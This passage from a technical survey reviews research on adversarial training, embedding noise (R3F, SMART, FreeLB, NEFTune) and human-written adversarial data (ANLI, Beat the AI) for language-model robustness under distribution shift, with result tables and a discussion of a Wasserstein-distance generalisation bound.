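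With RoBERTa-large, R3F's best run of ten matched SMART's published score on MNLI (91.1) and slightly exceeded it on SST-2 (97.0 against 96.9) and CoLA (71.2 against 70.6). SMART scored much higher on RTE (92.0 against 88.5), but its adversarial perturbation may not be the reason, since SMART with BERT-base kept nearly all of its RTE gain when the perturbation was removed. Compared with careful standard fine-tuning, R3F raised the median score from 90.8 to 91.1 on MNLI and from 68.4 to 70.6 on CoLA, but lowered it from 96.9 to 96.2 on SST-2.

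The noise in R3F may contribute very little, so its results may not show that noise works as well as an attack. The noise is about as long as the largest perturbation SMART allows, but its direction is random, so its penalty should be thousands of times smaller, and a weight λ of at most 5 would not make up the difference. Dropout, which was on at a rate of 10%, is a more likely source of disagreement between the two forward passes. If each pass switched off a different set of units, R3F was mainly training the model to give the same answer whichever units were off. *R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) relies on this effect alone. It runs each example through the model twice with different dropout, penalises the divergence between the two predictions, and reports substantial improvements for RoBERTa-large without perturbing the embeddings. Running R3F with σ set to zero would show how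 much the noise adds.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also tested an ordinary distribution shift. They expected staying close to the pretrained features to matter most across languages, so they fine-tuned a multilingual model, XLM-R Large, on English sentence pairs and tested it in 15 languages. R3F raised English accuracy from 89.1% to 89.4% and the average over the other 14 languages from 80.3% to 80.7%. R4F raised them to 89.6% and 80.8%. The gains in the other languages were about the same size as the gains in English, so there is no sign of effective robustness. Accuracy in Swahili, one of the hardest languages for the model, fell by more than a point with either method.

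There is better evidence that these methods protect pretrained features. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained only a new linear layer for each of six other GLUE tasks. On every task, either R3F or R4F scored highest and standard fine-tuning scored lowest. Both variants beat SMART, so protecting the features evidently doesn't require an adversarially chosen perturbation.

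### Noise and attack under the same shift

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*, ran the most useful comparison for ordinary distribution shift. They fine-tuned BERT-base with a consistency penalty, using either random noise or a search for the worst perturbation, and tried the same range of penalty strengths for both. Without further training, they then tested models trained on SST-2's short snippets of film reviews on IMDb's long reviews, and models trained on SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia on BioASQ's questions about biomedical articles. They repeated the comparison with three measures of divergence, and the table averages over the three. SQuAD and BioASQ scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and the rest are accuracies.

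| Test | Kind | Standard | Noise | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | In-distribution | 92.3 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| MNLI | In-distribution | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| SQuAD v2.0 | In-distribution | 76.5 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| IMDb | Ordinary shift | 87.7 | 88.6 | 87.5 |
| BioASQ | Ordinary shift | 57.1 | 59.2 | 60.9 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, harder version | Built to mislead | 54.0 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| HANS | Built to mislead | 58.4 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

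Searching for the worst perturbation helped most on tests built to mislead models. HANS, for example, contains sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so a model that judges by shared words fails. Worst-case perturbations raised accuracy on HANS by almost 7 points, compared with about 2 for noise.

On IMDb the order reversed. The two kinds of model were almost equally accurate on SST-2, but those trained with noise scored about a point higher on IMDb's long reviews, while those trained against an attacker did no better than standard BERT. Cheng and colleagues saw a weaker version of this reversal when they hid half of the training labels. Training against an attacker then gave better results on SST-2 (92.2 against 91.6) and slightly worse ones on IMDb (86.5 against 86.7). They suggest that the worst directions depend on the domain. The perturbation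 that most disturbs a model on a critic's one-line review may not correspond to anything that varies in an amateur's long one.

Worst-case training beat noise on both BioASQ and SQuAD. BERT-large beat BERT-base by 5.3 points on SQuAD and 6.4 on BioASQ, which suggests that each point gained on SQuAD brings about 1.2 points on BioASQ. By that rough standard, noise did 0.8 points better on BioASQ than its SQuAD gain predicts, and worst-case training did 0.6 points better, so neither has much effective robustness and the two differ little.

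These are small differences between single scores. Changing only the divergence gave worst-case models with IMDb accuracies from 86.7% to 88.3%. Dropout may also contribute to the gains of both versions, as in R3F, so the difference between noise and worst-case training is better evidence of the attacker's effect than either gain alone.

### NEFTune: noise in instruction tuning

By 2023 many researchers had moved from classifiers to instruction tuning, in which a pretrained model learns from example requests and answers to behave like an assistant. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, made one change to the usual training loop. They replaced the embeddings X with

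X′ = X + (α / √(Ld)) u

where L is the number of tokens, d is the number of coordinates per token, and each entry of u is a random number between −1 and 1. The model then trains on X′ with its ordinary loss. There is no gradient search or consistency penalty, so the method costs almost nothing. The noise has a length of about α/√3 however long the text is, or 2.9 when α is 5.

Jain and colleagues scored models mainly on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of an older model, text-davinci-003. In the 2024 version of the paper, which averages results over three seeds, they report that noise raised the win rate of LLaMA-2-7B trained on Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written answers, from 29.9% to 65.7%. On three other instruction datasets, the gains were between 6 and 10 points. Scores on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness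 stayed about the same.

In this case the noise itself clearly matters. For LLaMA-1 trained on Alpaca, with ChatGPT as the judge, the win rate was 48.5% without noise, 49.7% with α = 1, 62.0% with α = 10 and zero with α = 100. Dropout and weight decay, which are more familiar regularisers, gave no improvement. Up to α = 15, the largest value in the main experiments, every perturbed embedding in a sample of 5,200 training examples was still closest to its own token. This fits the idea that useful perturbations are small enough to leave the meaning intact. The distribution of the noise seems less important, because Yadav, in *Understanding and Improving Noisy Embedding Techniques in Instruction Finetuning*, found uniform and Gaussian noise comparable.

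Jain and colleagues also compared NEFTune with FreeLB. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-1-7B on the Evol-Instruct dataset, the win rate was 62.3% with standard fine-tuning, 63.5% with FreeLB and 67.5% with NEFTune. A careless implementation of FreeLB is unlikely, because they tuned its settings and Tom Goldstein, a member of the team, had also worked on FreeLB. But the comparison covers only one model and one dataset, and they did not report how much compute each method used.

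The NEFTune paper attributes the method's gains to less overfitting. After training on Alpaca, the NEFTune model had a higher loss on Alpaca's own examples than one trained without noise, but a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct, and its answers copied less of the training answers' wording. Two other results complicate this explanation. Adding noise during generation brought back much of the training wording, so the model had apparently memorised it but associated it with noisy inputs. The gain was also as large after one pass through the data as after three, so it does not depend on repeating examples.

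### Longer answers or better ones?

The main objection to these results is that NEFTune makes answers longer. LLaMA-2 trained on Alpaca averaged 375 characters per answer without noise and 1,062 with it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) notes that AlpacaEval is known to favour longer answers and proposes a statistical correction.

Jain and colleagues anticipated the objection and tried to lengthen a standard model's answers in other ways. Asking LLaMA-1 for long and comprehensive answers raised its win rate from 32.4% to 48.0%. Preventing it from stopping before 250 tokens raised the win rate only to 38.6%. Those answers were slightly longer than NEFTune's, which won 62.0% of the time, so length alone is not enough to match NEFTune's win rate. But when the model was asked for long answers, they were little more than half as long as NEFTune's, and a model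 that cannot stop may just ramble, so neither test shows how a naturally long answer would have scored.

The researchers also judged 140 pairs of answers themselves, in random order. They preferred NEFTune's answer in 88 pairs and called 22 a draw, so NEFTune won 75% of the pairs that weren't draws. GPT-4 gave NEFTune a 93% win rate on the same pairs. GPT-4 therefore exaggerated the preference, and human judges may like longer answers too.

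A fairer comparison would be with a model trained to write long answers. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, 2024) argues that researchers should first compare a new instruction-tuning method with a model trained only on the longest answers in a dataset. Jain and colleagues' length controls all apply during generation, so they don't show how NEFTune would compare with that baseline.

Two more recent papers add little. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) repeats that NEFTune does not improve results on the multiple-choice tests. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) applies the method to finding names, dates and sums in financial text, and cites the original AlpacaEval scores as support for it.

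### How much of the gain needs an attacker

Cheng and colleagues' experiments give the best estimate for pretrained classifiers. Averaged over tasks and divergences, training with noise gained 0.9 points in-distribution, compared with 1.6 for worst-case training. The gains were 1.5 and 1.8 under ordinary shift, and 2.3 and 5.4 on the misleading tests. So perturbation of any kind, perhaps with help from dropout, accounts for a little over half of the in-distribution gain and most of the gain under ordinary shift. Choosing the worst perturbation accounted for a larger share of the gain in the older recurrent networks.

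These shares probably make adversarial perturbations look better than they are relative to random noise, because none of the comparisons gives both methods the same compute. By Aghajanyan and colleagues' count, one SMART update takes as much compute as one and a half R3F updates, and longer training alone can raise scores. In the only comparison with FreeLB on instruction-tuned models, noise scored higher, but the metric is biased towards longer responses.

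## 2021: a proof for nearby distributions and its test on BERT

Perturbing embeddings gives small gains under ordinary distribution shift, but those experiments don't explain why it should help on text from a new source. In *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) gave the strongest theoretical argument for expecting it to help. They proved that if small changes to a model's training inputs barely change its loss, its loss will also be similar on any distribution close enough to the training distribution. When they fine-tuned BERT adversarially, its scores on text from other sources mostly improved, but the theorem covers far smaller shifts than the ones they tested.

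### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

Yi and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions with the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this is how far the grains of one pile must move to form the other, using the rearrangement that makes this distance smallest. W₂ measures the movement as the square root of the average squared distance that the grains travel, and W∞ measures it as the longest distance that any grain travels.

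For example, suppose three training examples lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. If the new data lie at 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1, W∞ and W₂ are both 0.1. If the new data lie at 0, 1 and 5, only one point moves, by 3 units, so W∞ is 3 and W₂ is √(9/3) ≈ 1.7. W∞ matches adversarial training more closely, because a perturbation budget also limits how far each input can move.

### The theorem

Let f(x) be the model's expected loss on input x. Yi and colleagues call a model input-robust if

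average over training examples of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 2r of |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ] ≤ τ

In other words, moving every coordinate of an input by up to 2r changes the loss by at most τ on average. Their first theorem concerns the highest expected loss on any distribution within W∞ distance r of the training distribution. With probability at least 1 − p, this loss differs from the average training loss by at most

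τ + M √( [ (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) × ln 2 + 2 ln(1/p) ] / n )

Here M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of coordinates in an input, and n is the number of training examples. D is the greatest distance between any two inputs, measured by adding up the differences in all coordinates. The bound doesn't include the number of parameters, which is an advantage over older bounds that get worse as models grow.

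The proof has three steps:

1. A distribution within W∞ distance r is the training distribution with each point moved by at most r. The worst one moves every point to the nearby position with the highest loss. Its loss is therefore the average worst-case loss, which adversarial training tries to reduce.
2. The training set contains only n points, so the proof divides the input space into cells no wider than r. If a new point starts in the same cell as a training example and moves by up to r, it is still within 2r of that example. Input-robustness then limits the average difference in loss to τ.
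3. By chance, some cells contain too many or too few training examples. The square-root term covers this error and grows with the number of cells, which is at most (2d)^(2D/r² + 1).

Yi and colleagues also prove that adversarial training can find an input-robust model, assuming, among other things, that the loss has a single peak within the perturbation budget, which is plausible only for small budgets. They conclude that the excess loss on nearby distributions shrinks roughly as 1/√n + 1/T, where T is the number of training steps. This expression omits the number of cells, which multiplies the first term and can be enormous.

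### Putting numbers into the bound

BERT-base represents each token with 768 numbers. If d = 768 and r = D = 1, the exponent is 3, and 1,536³ × ln 2 is about 2.5 billion. The square-root term therefore exceeds M unless there are more than about 2.5 billion training examples. No loss can exceed M, so the bound is uninformative with fewer examples. With SST-2's 67,000 examples, the term is about 194 times M.

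These settings also keep the number of examples needed low. An input of 128 tokens has 98,304 coordinates, and using that for d raises the number to about 5 quadrillion. Setting r equal to D lets any input move all the way to any other, so a model could be input-robust only if its loss were nearly the same everywhere. Halving r to 0.5 while keeping d at 768 raises the number to about 3 × 10²⁸.

The bound is therefore useless for realistic text datasets. A small r gives too many cells, and no useful model has a small τ when r is large. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds become vacuous for distant distributions, and give the example of photographs and cartoons, which differ in most pixels. Adversarial training might still help in such cases, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

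### Is a new domain a small move?

A change of domain in text looks more like the change from photographs to cartoons than a small perturbation. In *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured how far BERT's word embeddings are from their three nearest neighbours. The average ℓ2 distance was 0.77 for the hundred most frequent words and 1.30 for the rarest group they examined.

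Yi and colleagues trained BERT with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. If that budget covers the whole input, as it does in FreeLB, it is about enough to turn one common word into a neighbouring word in embedding space. Their ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 per coordinate lets each word move at most 0.028, about 1/28 of the distance from a common word to its neighbours. The shift from SST-2 to IMDb is much larger, since turning a one-line SST-2 snippet into an IMDb review would change almost every word and add several paragraphs.

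*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that small changes to each input keep two distributions close in Wasserstein distance, while other kinds of shift, which need different assumptions, can move them arbitrarily far apart.

Two inputs can also have a distance of zero but opposite correct labels. The one-word review "Predictable" has the same embedding whether it describes a thriller or a kettle, but it is negative for the thriller and positive for the kettle. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the same input has the same distribution of labels in every domain.

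Perhaps the distance should be measured in a later layer of the network, where a short and a long review with the same opinion may be close together. That argument would require measuring how far apart the domains are in that layer and showing that perturbing embeddings makes the model stable over that distance, and Yi and colleagues did neither.

### What happened on BERT

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on one source and tested it on another, using dataset pairs from Hendrycks and colleagues. During fine-tuning, they searched for the worst embedding perturbation in three steps. In STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are, and its score is the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The other datasets' scores are accuracies. Within STS-B, MSRvid and Images contain captions, and Headlines and MSRpar contain news.

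| Trained on → tested on | Standard | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | In-distribution change (ℓ2 / ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 90.06 | 91.50 | 91.32 | 0.00 / +0.35 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 87.00 | 88.53 | 88.07 | +0.52 / +0.32 |
| MNLI telephone → letters | 82.45 | 83.76 | 84.07 | +0.15 / −0.11 |
| MNLI telephone → face-to-face | 81.56 | 83.59 | 83.59 | +0.15 / −0.11 |
| STS-B Images → MSRvid | 89.52 | 90.61 | 90.09 | −0.57 / −1.99 |
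| STS-B MSRvid → Images | 84.12 | 83.63 | 83.11 | −1.10 / −1.90 |
| STS-B Headlines → MSRpar | 62.07 | 64.48 | 67.67 | −0.86 / −1.84 |
| STS-B MSRpar → Headlines | 75.58 | 75.27 | 76.12 | −0.22 / 0.00 |

Adversarial training raised 13 of the 16 scores under distribution shift. The MNLI results are the most encouraging, because accuracy on the new genres rose by 1.3 to 2.0 points while accuracy on telephone conversations hardly changed, which looks like effective robustness. The sentiment results are similar, although both datasets consist of film reviews. Adversarial training on SST-2 with the ℓ2 budget raised BERT's accuracy by 1.44 points on IMDb but did not raise it on SST-2.

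The results on STS-B are more mixed. Yi and colleagues emphasise that adversarial training reduced the gap between in-distribution and shifted scores. For the model trained on MSRvid and tested on Images, adversarial training with the ℓ∞ budget reduced the gap from 14.43 to 13.54, but scores fell on both sources. The largest gain, 5.6 points on MSRpar after training on Headlines, came with a loss of 1.84 points on Headlines.

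The gains are small enough that details of the set-up matter. Yi and colleagues report one score for each condition, with no spread across random seeds. Cheng and colleagues found no such gain when they trained BERT-base on SST-2 and tested it on IMDb. Their standard model scored 2.4 points lower on IMDb than Yi and colleagues' standard model, a larger difference than the gain Yi and colleagues reported. Yi and colleagues also did not compare adversarial training with random noise or with a standard model given the same amount of computation.

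Pretraining may already provide some of the stability that the theorem requires. Yi and colleagues perturbed the embeddings of three networks with the same structure and measured how much the last layer changed. It changed least in RoBERTa, more in BERT, and most in a randomly initialised network. The order matches how well these models handle new domains, but RoBERTa was also trained on more text than BERT, so the comparison doesn't show that stability is the cause.

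### Why a larger budget eventually hurts

To test the effect of a larger perturbation budget, Yi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on copies with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. As the budget grew, accuracy on the corrupted images first rose and then fell. Their explanation is that accuracy under shift depends on both stability and ordinary accuracy. A small budget improves stability while barely lowering ordinary accuracy, but a large one lowers ordinary accuracy by more than the extra stability can make up for.

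In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) report that accuracy on corrupted images in the same test was 74.5% with standard training, 82.7% with adversarial training at a budget of 1/255 of the pixel range, and 73.8% at 8/255, the usual budget for defending against attacks. Even the best budget lowered accuracy on clean images, from 95.1% to 93.3%. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also reports that accuracy falls on almost all corruptions once the budget passes 1 or 2. Some of the earlier pessimism about adversarial training and image corruptions therefore came from testing models trained with budgets meant for defending against attacks.

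The best budget also depends on the shift. In Yi and colleagues' main experiment, adversarially trained models did worse on images with fog or low contrast. The researchers suspect that these corruptions shrink the pixel values, which makes a fixed budget relatively large. Smaller budgets did work better on both corruptions.

Kireev and colleagues also found that adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 helped against corruptions about ten times that size. So the large distance between text domains doesn't rule out a benefit on BERT, even though the theorem doesn't cover domains that far apart. But the benefit may depend heavily on the dataset. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Kireev and colleagues' best ℓ2 model gained only 0.9 points on corrupted images. Yi and colleagues report a gain of 21 points on the full ImageNet, from a very low baseline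 of 15%.

The BERT experiments used only one perturbation budget per norm, so they don't show where the peak lies for text. There is probably a peak, because a large enough perturbation turns "good" into "bad" while the label stays the same. NEFTune's random noise also worked best at moderate strength.

### Later theory

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, keep the idea of stability within cells but drop the requirement that every point move only slightly. Their bound on the loss in a new domain is the training loss plus

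M × d(S, T) + 2τ + 3M √( [ 2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/p) ] / n )

where K is the number of cells and τ limits how much the loss can vary within a cell. The distance d(S, T) adds up the differences between the two domains' shares of examples in each cell. If three cells hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the training data but 40%, 30% and 30% of the new data, d(S, T) is 0.2. Movement within a cell costs nothing.

This bound is easier to satisfy. Its last term falls below M once there are about 12 training examples per cell, so SST-2 could support roughly 5,000 cells. But if the new domain falls entirely into cells with no training data, d(S, T) is 2 and the bound is again vacuous. Zou and colleagues also link stability to flat minima, parameter settings around which the loss changes slowly. They prove the link only for a simple network with one hidden layer, and the result is better evidence for smoothness in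 general than for adversarial training.

Other theory suggests that adversarial training can make a model less robust to some shifts. Moayeri and colleagues show that in linear regression it adds a penalty on the weights, and that the norm used to bound the perturbations affects whether this penalty favors spurious features. If the perturbations are bounded in ℓ2 norm, the penalty grows with the ℓ2 norm of the weights. A weight of 1 on a genuine feature gives a norm of 1, while weights of 0.5 on that feature and 0.5 on a spurious one give 0.71, so using the spurious feature reduces the penalty. If the perturbations are bounded in ℓ∞ norm, the penalty grows with the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so using the spurious feature reduces the penalty only if its values have a larger scale than the genuine feature's.

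The image experiments fit this account. After allowing for their lower accuracy on ordinary images, adversarially trained models did no worse than standard ones on noise and blur, which leave the link between object and background intact. But they did worse on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

Wang and colleagues (2026) find that perturbations under either norm can reduce robustness when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the genuine one and strongly correlated with the label. They note that how easily a model can learn each feature is hard to measure in real data. This makes it difficult to say in advance which case a set of film reviews belongs to. The BERT results don't show which case applies either, since neither norm was consistently better.

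Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the most direct reply to Yi and colleagues in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*. They argue that Wasserstein distance poorly describes real changes of domain, which are large and varied. On four image datasets with such changes, ordinary adversarial training raised average accuracy only from 71.1% to 71.2%, and it lowered accuracy on one of them, NICO, from 70.7% to 68.2%.

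Wang and colleagues' remedy is to make all images from one training domain share a perturbation. A shared perturbation can't be tailored to a single image, so it acts more like a change of background or style. On NICO, models trained this way stayed accurate at large perturbation budgets, where models trained with ordinary adversarial training lost accuracy. The method needs training data from several labelled domains. Text collections often have these, such as Amazon's product categories, but Wang's team tested the method only on images.

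## 2020 to 2022: training on examples people wrote to fool a model

Embedding perturbations leave a text almost unchanged, so they can't expose a model to anything very new. A person trying to fool the model can change the topic, the grammar or the kind of reasoning involved, as long as other people still agree on the correct answer. The person replaces the inner maximisation in Mądry and colleagues' objective, and the budget ε is removed. If people wrote enough varied examples, training on them might also prepare a model for ordinary distribution shifts.

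### Writing, checking and retraining

Researchers call this procedure adversarial data collection. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used it to build ANLI, the collection of sentence pairs on which SMART and ALUM raised scores. Each round worked as follows:

1. A worker saw a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence that contradicted the passage.
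2. The model predicted the label, and the worker saw its probabilities.
3. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.
4. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled disagreements.
5. The researchers added the new examples to the training data and trained a stronger model for the next round.

FreeLB attacks the current model at every update, whereas these workers attacked models that changed only occasionally. Model errors confirmed by other people fell from 18.3% of examples in the first round to 8.6% in the third. Confirmation matters because an apparent error may be the worker's mistake. In the first round, the model disagreed with the worker on 29.7% of examples, but other people confirmed fewer than two-thirds of these as model errors.

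Early results were encouraging. Nie and colleagues replaced some of their ordinary training data, from SNLI and MNLI, with ANLI's 163,000 adversarial examples, keeping the total the same. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on first-round ANLI questions rose from 48.0% to 73.3%. The researchers concluded that adversarial data are more efficient than ordinary data, but accuracy hardly changed on the ordinary tests, SNLI (93.2% to 93.3%) and MNLI's mismatched genres (90.6% to 90.7%).

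Adding ANLI to the ordinary data also raised accuracy on a test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Accuracy on tests of negation and misleading word overlap changed by less than a percentage point. Numbers appeared in 38% of the first-round examples that Nie and colleagues categorised, so the model trained on many examples involving them.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, applied the idea to reading comprehension. Workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and highlighted the answers. A question counted as fooling the model if the model's answer overlapped too little with the worker's. The researchers collected 10,000 training questions against each of three models: BiDAF (an older recurrent network), BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. The table shows answer-overlap scores for RoBERTa-large after training on each set, or on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions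 about the same passages. Natural Questions tests an ordinary distribution shift, while DROP contains questions, many about quantities, that workers wrote to fool BiDAF.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 |
| Written to beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
| Written to beat BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 |
| Written to beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 |

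Training on questions that fooled the weakest model improved performance on Natural Questions, but training on those that fooled the strongest model slightly reduced it. The drop in performance on SQuAD disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set instead of training on them alone. However, SQuAD's questions came from an earlier project, so differences between the workers, their pay or their instructions could explain some of these results.

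### A randomised comparison

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) removed that problem by randomly assigning workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT-large, another tried to fool ELECTRA-large, a transformer of similar size, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each. Workers earned $0.75 for five questions, and those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000, and its 741 workers wrote over 150,000 questions.

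To equalise the datasets, the researchers counted how many of the five questions about each passage had fooled the model. If two had, they took:

- those two questions for the "fooling" dataset
- two of the five adversarial attempts at random, successful or not, for the "random attempts" dataset
- two questions at random from the group with no model, for the "standard" dataset

The researchers left out passages on which nobody had fooled the model. This gave three datasets of about 11,300 training questions each for BERT, and three slightly larger ones for ELECTRA. They then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on every dataset, ten times each, and tested them on 12 question-answering datasets from other sources.

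Training on standard questions usually gave better results than training on fooling questions. When workers attacked BERT and BERT was also the model being trained, standard questions led to significantly higher scores on 9 of the 12 datasets, and by more than 10 points on 6 of them. Scores are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. The next table compares the two kinds of training on five test sets, with the score for fooling questions listed first. Workers wrote the last two test sets to fool a model.

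| Test set | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical articles) | 23.5 / 35.1 | 35.6 / 41.3 | 32.4 / 40.6 |
| NewsQA (news) | 22.7 / 32.0 | 33.8 / 44.0 | 28.5 / 35.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 16.1 / 28.6 | 37.0 / 47.0 | 23.8 / 29.0 |
| DROP | 11.5 / 14.6 | 34.1 / 24.4 | 19.9 / 17.5 |
| Questions written to beat RoBERTa | 11.0 / 9.1 | 21.9 / 12.8 | 13.8 / 11.6 |

Training on questions written to fool a model helped against other adversarial questions. It raised RoBERTa's score by 9.1 points on the questions Bartolo and colleagues collected to fool RoBERTa. BERT benefited less, and it scored 5 points lower on the questions written to fool BiDAF than it did after training on standard data.

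BERT's results probably overstate the harm of training on questions written to fool a model. Its scores after this training varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points on BioASQ compared with 1.3 for RoBERTa, so some of the BERT runs may have trained badly. Averaged over the 12 datasets, BERT scored 9.8 points lower after training on fooling questions than after training on standard ones, and RoBERTa scored 5.9 points lower. A stronger model may lose less from hard training questions, but two models are weak evidence for a trend.

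### What the bonus did to the questions

Since the workers were assigned at random, the bonus and the presence of a model must explain the differences between the groups' questions. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, "when" began 148 of the standard questions, 103 of the random attempts and 50 of the fooling questions. In the same order, the counts for "who" were 220, 182 and 159, and those for "what" were 416, 492 and 587. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers earned no bonus by asking for them. The fooling questions therefore gave a model trained on them few examples of some of the most common kinds of question.

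This shift could also explain the exception, DROP, where RoBERTa scored almost 10 points higher after training on fooling questions than after training on standard ones. Kaushik and colleagues sorted 100 questions from each dataset by type and found that 11 of the fooling questions and 18 of the random attempts needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the standard questions. Practice with numbers would help on DROP. But the samples are small, and the explanation doesn't fit the questions written against ELECTRA. Those needed numerical reasoning no more often than the standard ones (8 and 9 in 100, against 10), yet training on random attempts against ELECTRA still raised RoBERTa's DROP score by about 7 points. DROP's questions were also written to defeat a model, which may matter more, because adversarial training questions helped on other test sets written that way.

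### Adding adversarial questions to ordinary ones

Kaushik and colleagues also added each dataset to the 23,100 ordinary questions they had originally trained the models on. The table gives the average exact-match score over the 12 outside datasets, with BERT as the model that workers tried to fool. It omits ELECTRA because ten of its twelve published scores for original plus fooling questions are identical to BERT's, which looks like a copying error.

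| Questions from the study | BERT, alone | BERT, added to original | RoBERTa, alone | RoBERTa, added to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2 | – | 46.6 |
| Fooling | 23.4 | 29.3 | 38.0 | 42.2 |
| Random attempts | 30.2 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Standard | 33.2 | 35.4 | 43.9 | 47.7 |

RoBERTa scored 73.5 on the original validation set when trained on the original data, but 41.4 when trained only on questions people wrote to fool a model. Training on both nearly eliminated the drop, bringing the score to 72.6.

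On the outside datasets, all three additions to the training data helped BERT, but standard questions helped most. RoBERTa averaged 4.4 points lower with the fooling questions than without them, and its TriviaQA score fell from 47.5 to 38.8. Adding a random sample of the attempts raised its average slightly, to within a point of its average with standard questions.

For ordinary shift, these averages suggest that whether a question fools the model matters more than the adversarial process, though Kaushik and colleagues conclude the opposite. With either model, including failed attempts in the training set alongside successful ones closes more than two-thirds of the gap between fooling and standard questions. Selecting only the successes narrows the mix of questions. It may also collect mistakes, because a question with a wrongly marked answer will often count as a success. Other workers checked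 only about a fifth of the questions, so some of these mistakes probably stayed in the training data.

In *Dynabench*, which describes the platform used for several of these studies, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that adversarial collection can produce unnatural data and recommend combining it with ordinary data. They also report that an ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.64 for MNLI. Kaushik and colleagues compared equal numbers of adversarial and standard questions, so a comparison at equal cost would have favoured standard questions even more.

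### Twenty rounds instead of one

One round of attacks may find only a model's most obvious weaknesses. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, therefore ran 20 rounds, about one a day. They used only ten passages to make this feasible. Workers wrote sentences that did or did not follow from the passages. One group tried to fool a RoBERTa-large model that the researchers retrained after each round, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote without a model. Each method produced about 7,000 checked examples, including those that failed to fool the model.

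The test used about 1,000 examples that the researchers and other specialists wrote without a model present. Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but not afterward. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples written to fool the changing model reached 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial examples were more varied and had longer, more complex sentences. Their labels were also harder to guess without the passage. A model that saw only the worker's sentence guessed 69.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% for ordinary data.

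These results show that a long series of attacks can improve accuracy on questions that nobody designed to fool a model, but the test used the same ten passages as the training data. Wallace and colleagues also tested the final models on HANS and on MNLI's mismatched genres, where the models from all three methods were about as accurate as the model they had started from. The additional variety had improved accuracy on questions about those ten passages, with no measurable benefit on the other two tests.

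Twenty rounds of paid attacks on every topic would be very expensive, so researchers have also tried to imitate the attackers. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) describes a generator that learns from human-written ANLI attacks and produces more of them. With 10,000 generated examples in training, about 1,000 human examples were enough to improve accuracy on later ANLI rounds, but fewer than 500 were not. Accuracy on the first round, where the human examples came from, fell unless the generator had learned from 8,000 of them. The later rounds are also adversarial, so the results are evidence about new attacks, not ordinary distribution shift.

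### A classifier that must almost never fail

For some uses, avoiding rare failures matters more than average accuracy. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with a deliberately simple task. A language model continued a story by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. The main difficulty was covering the many ways an injury can be described, and coverage was later the main difficulty for chat models too.

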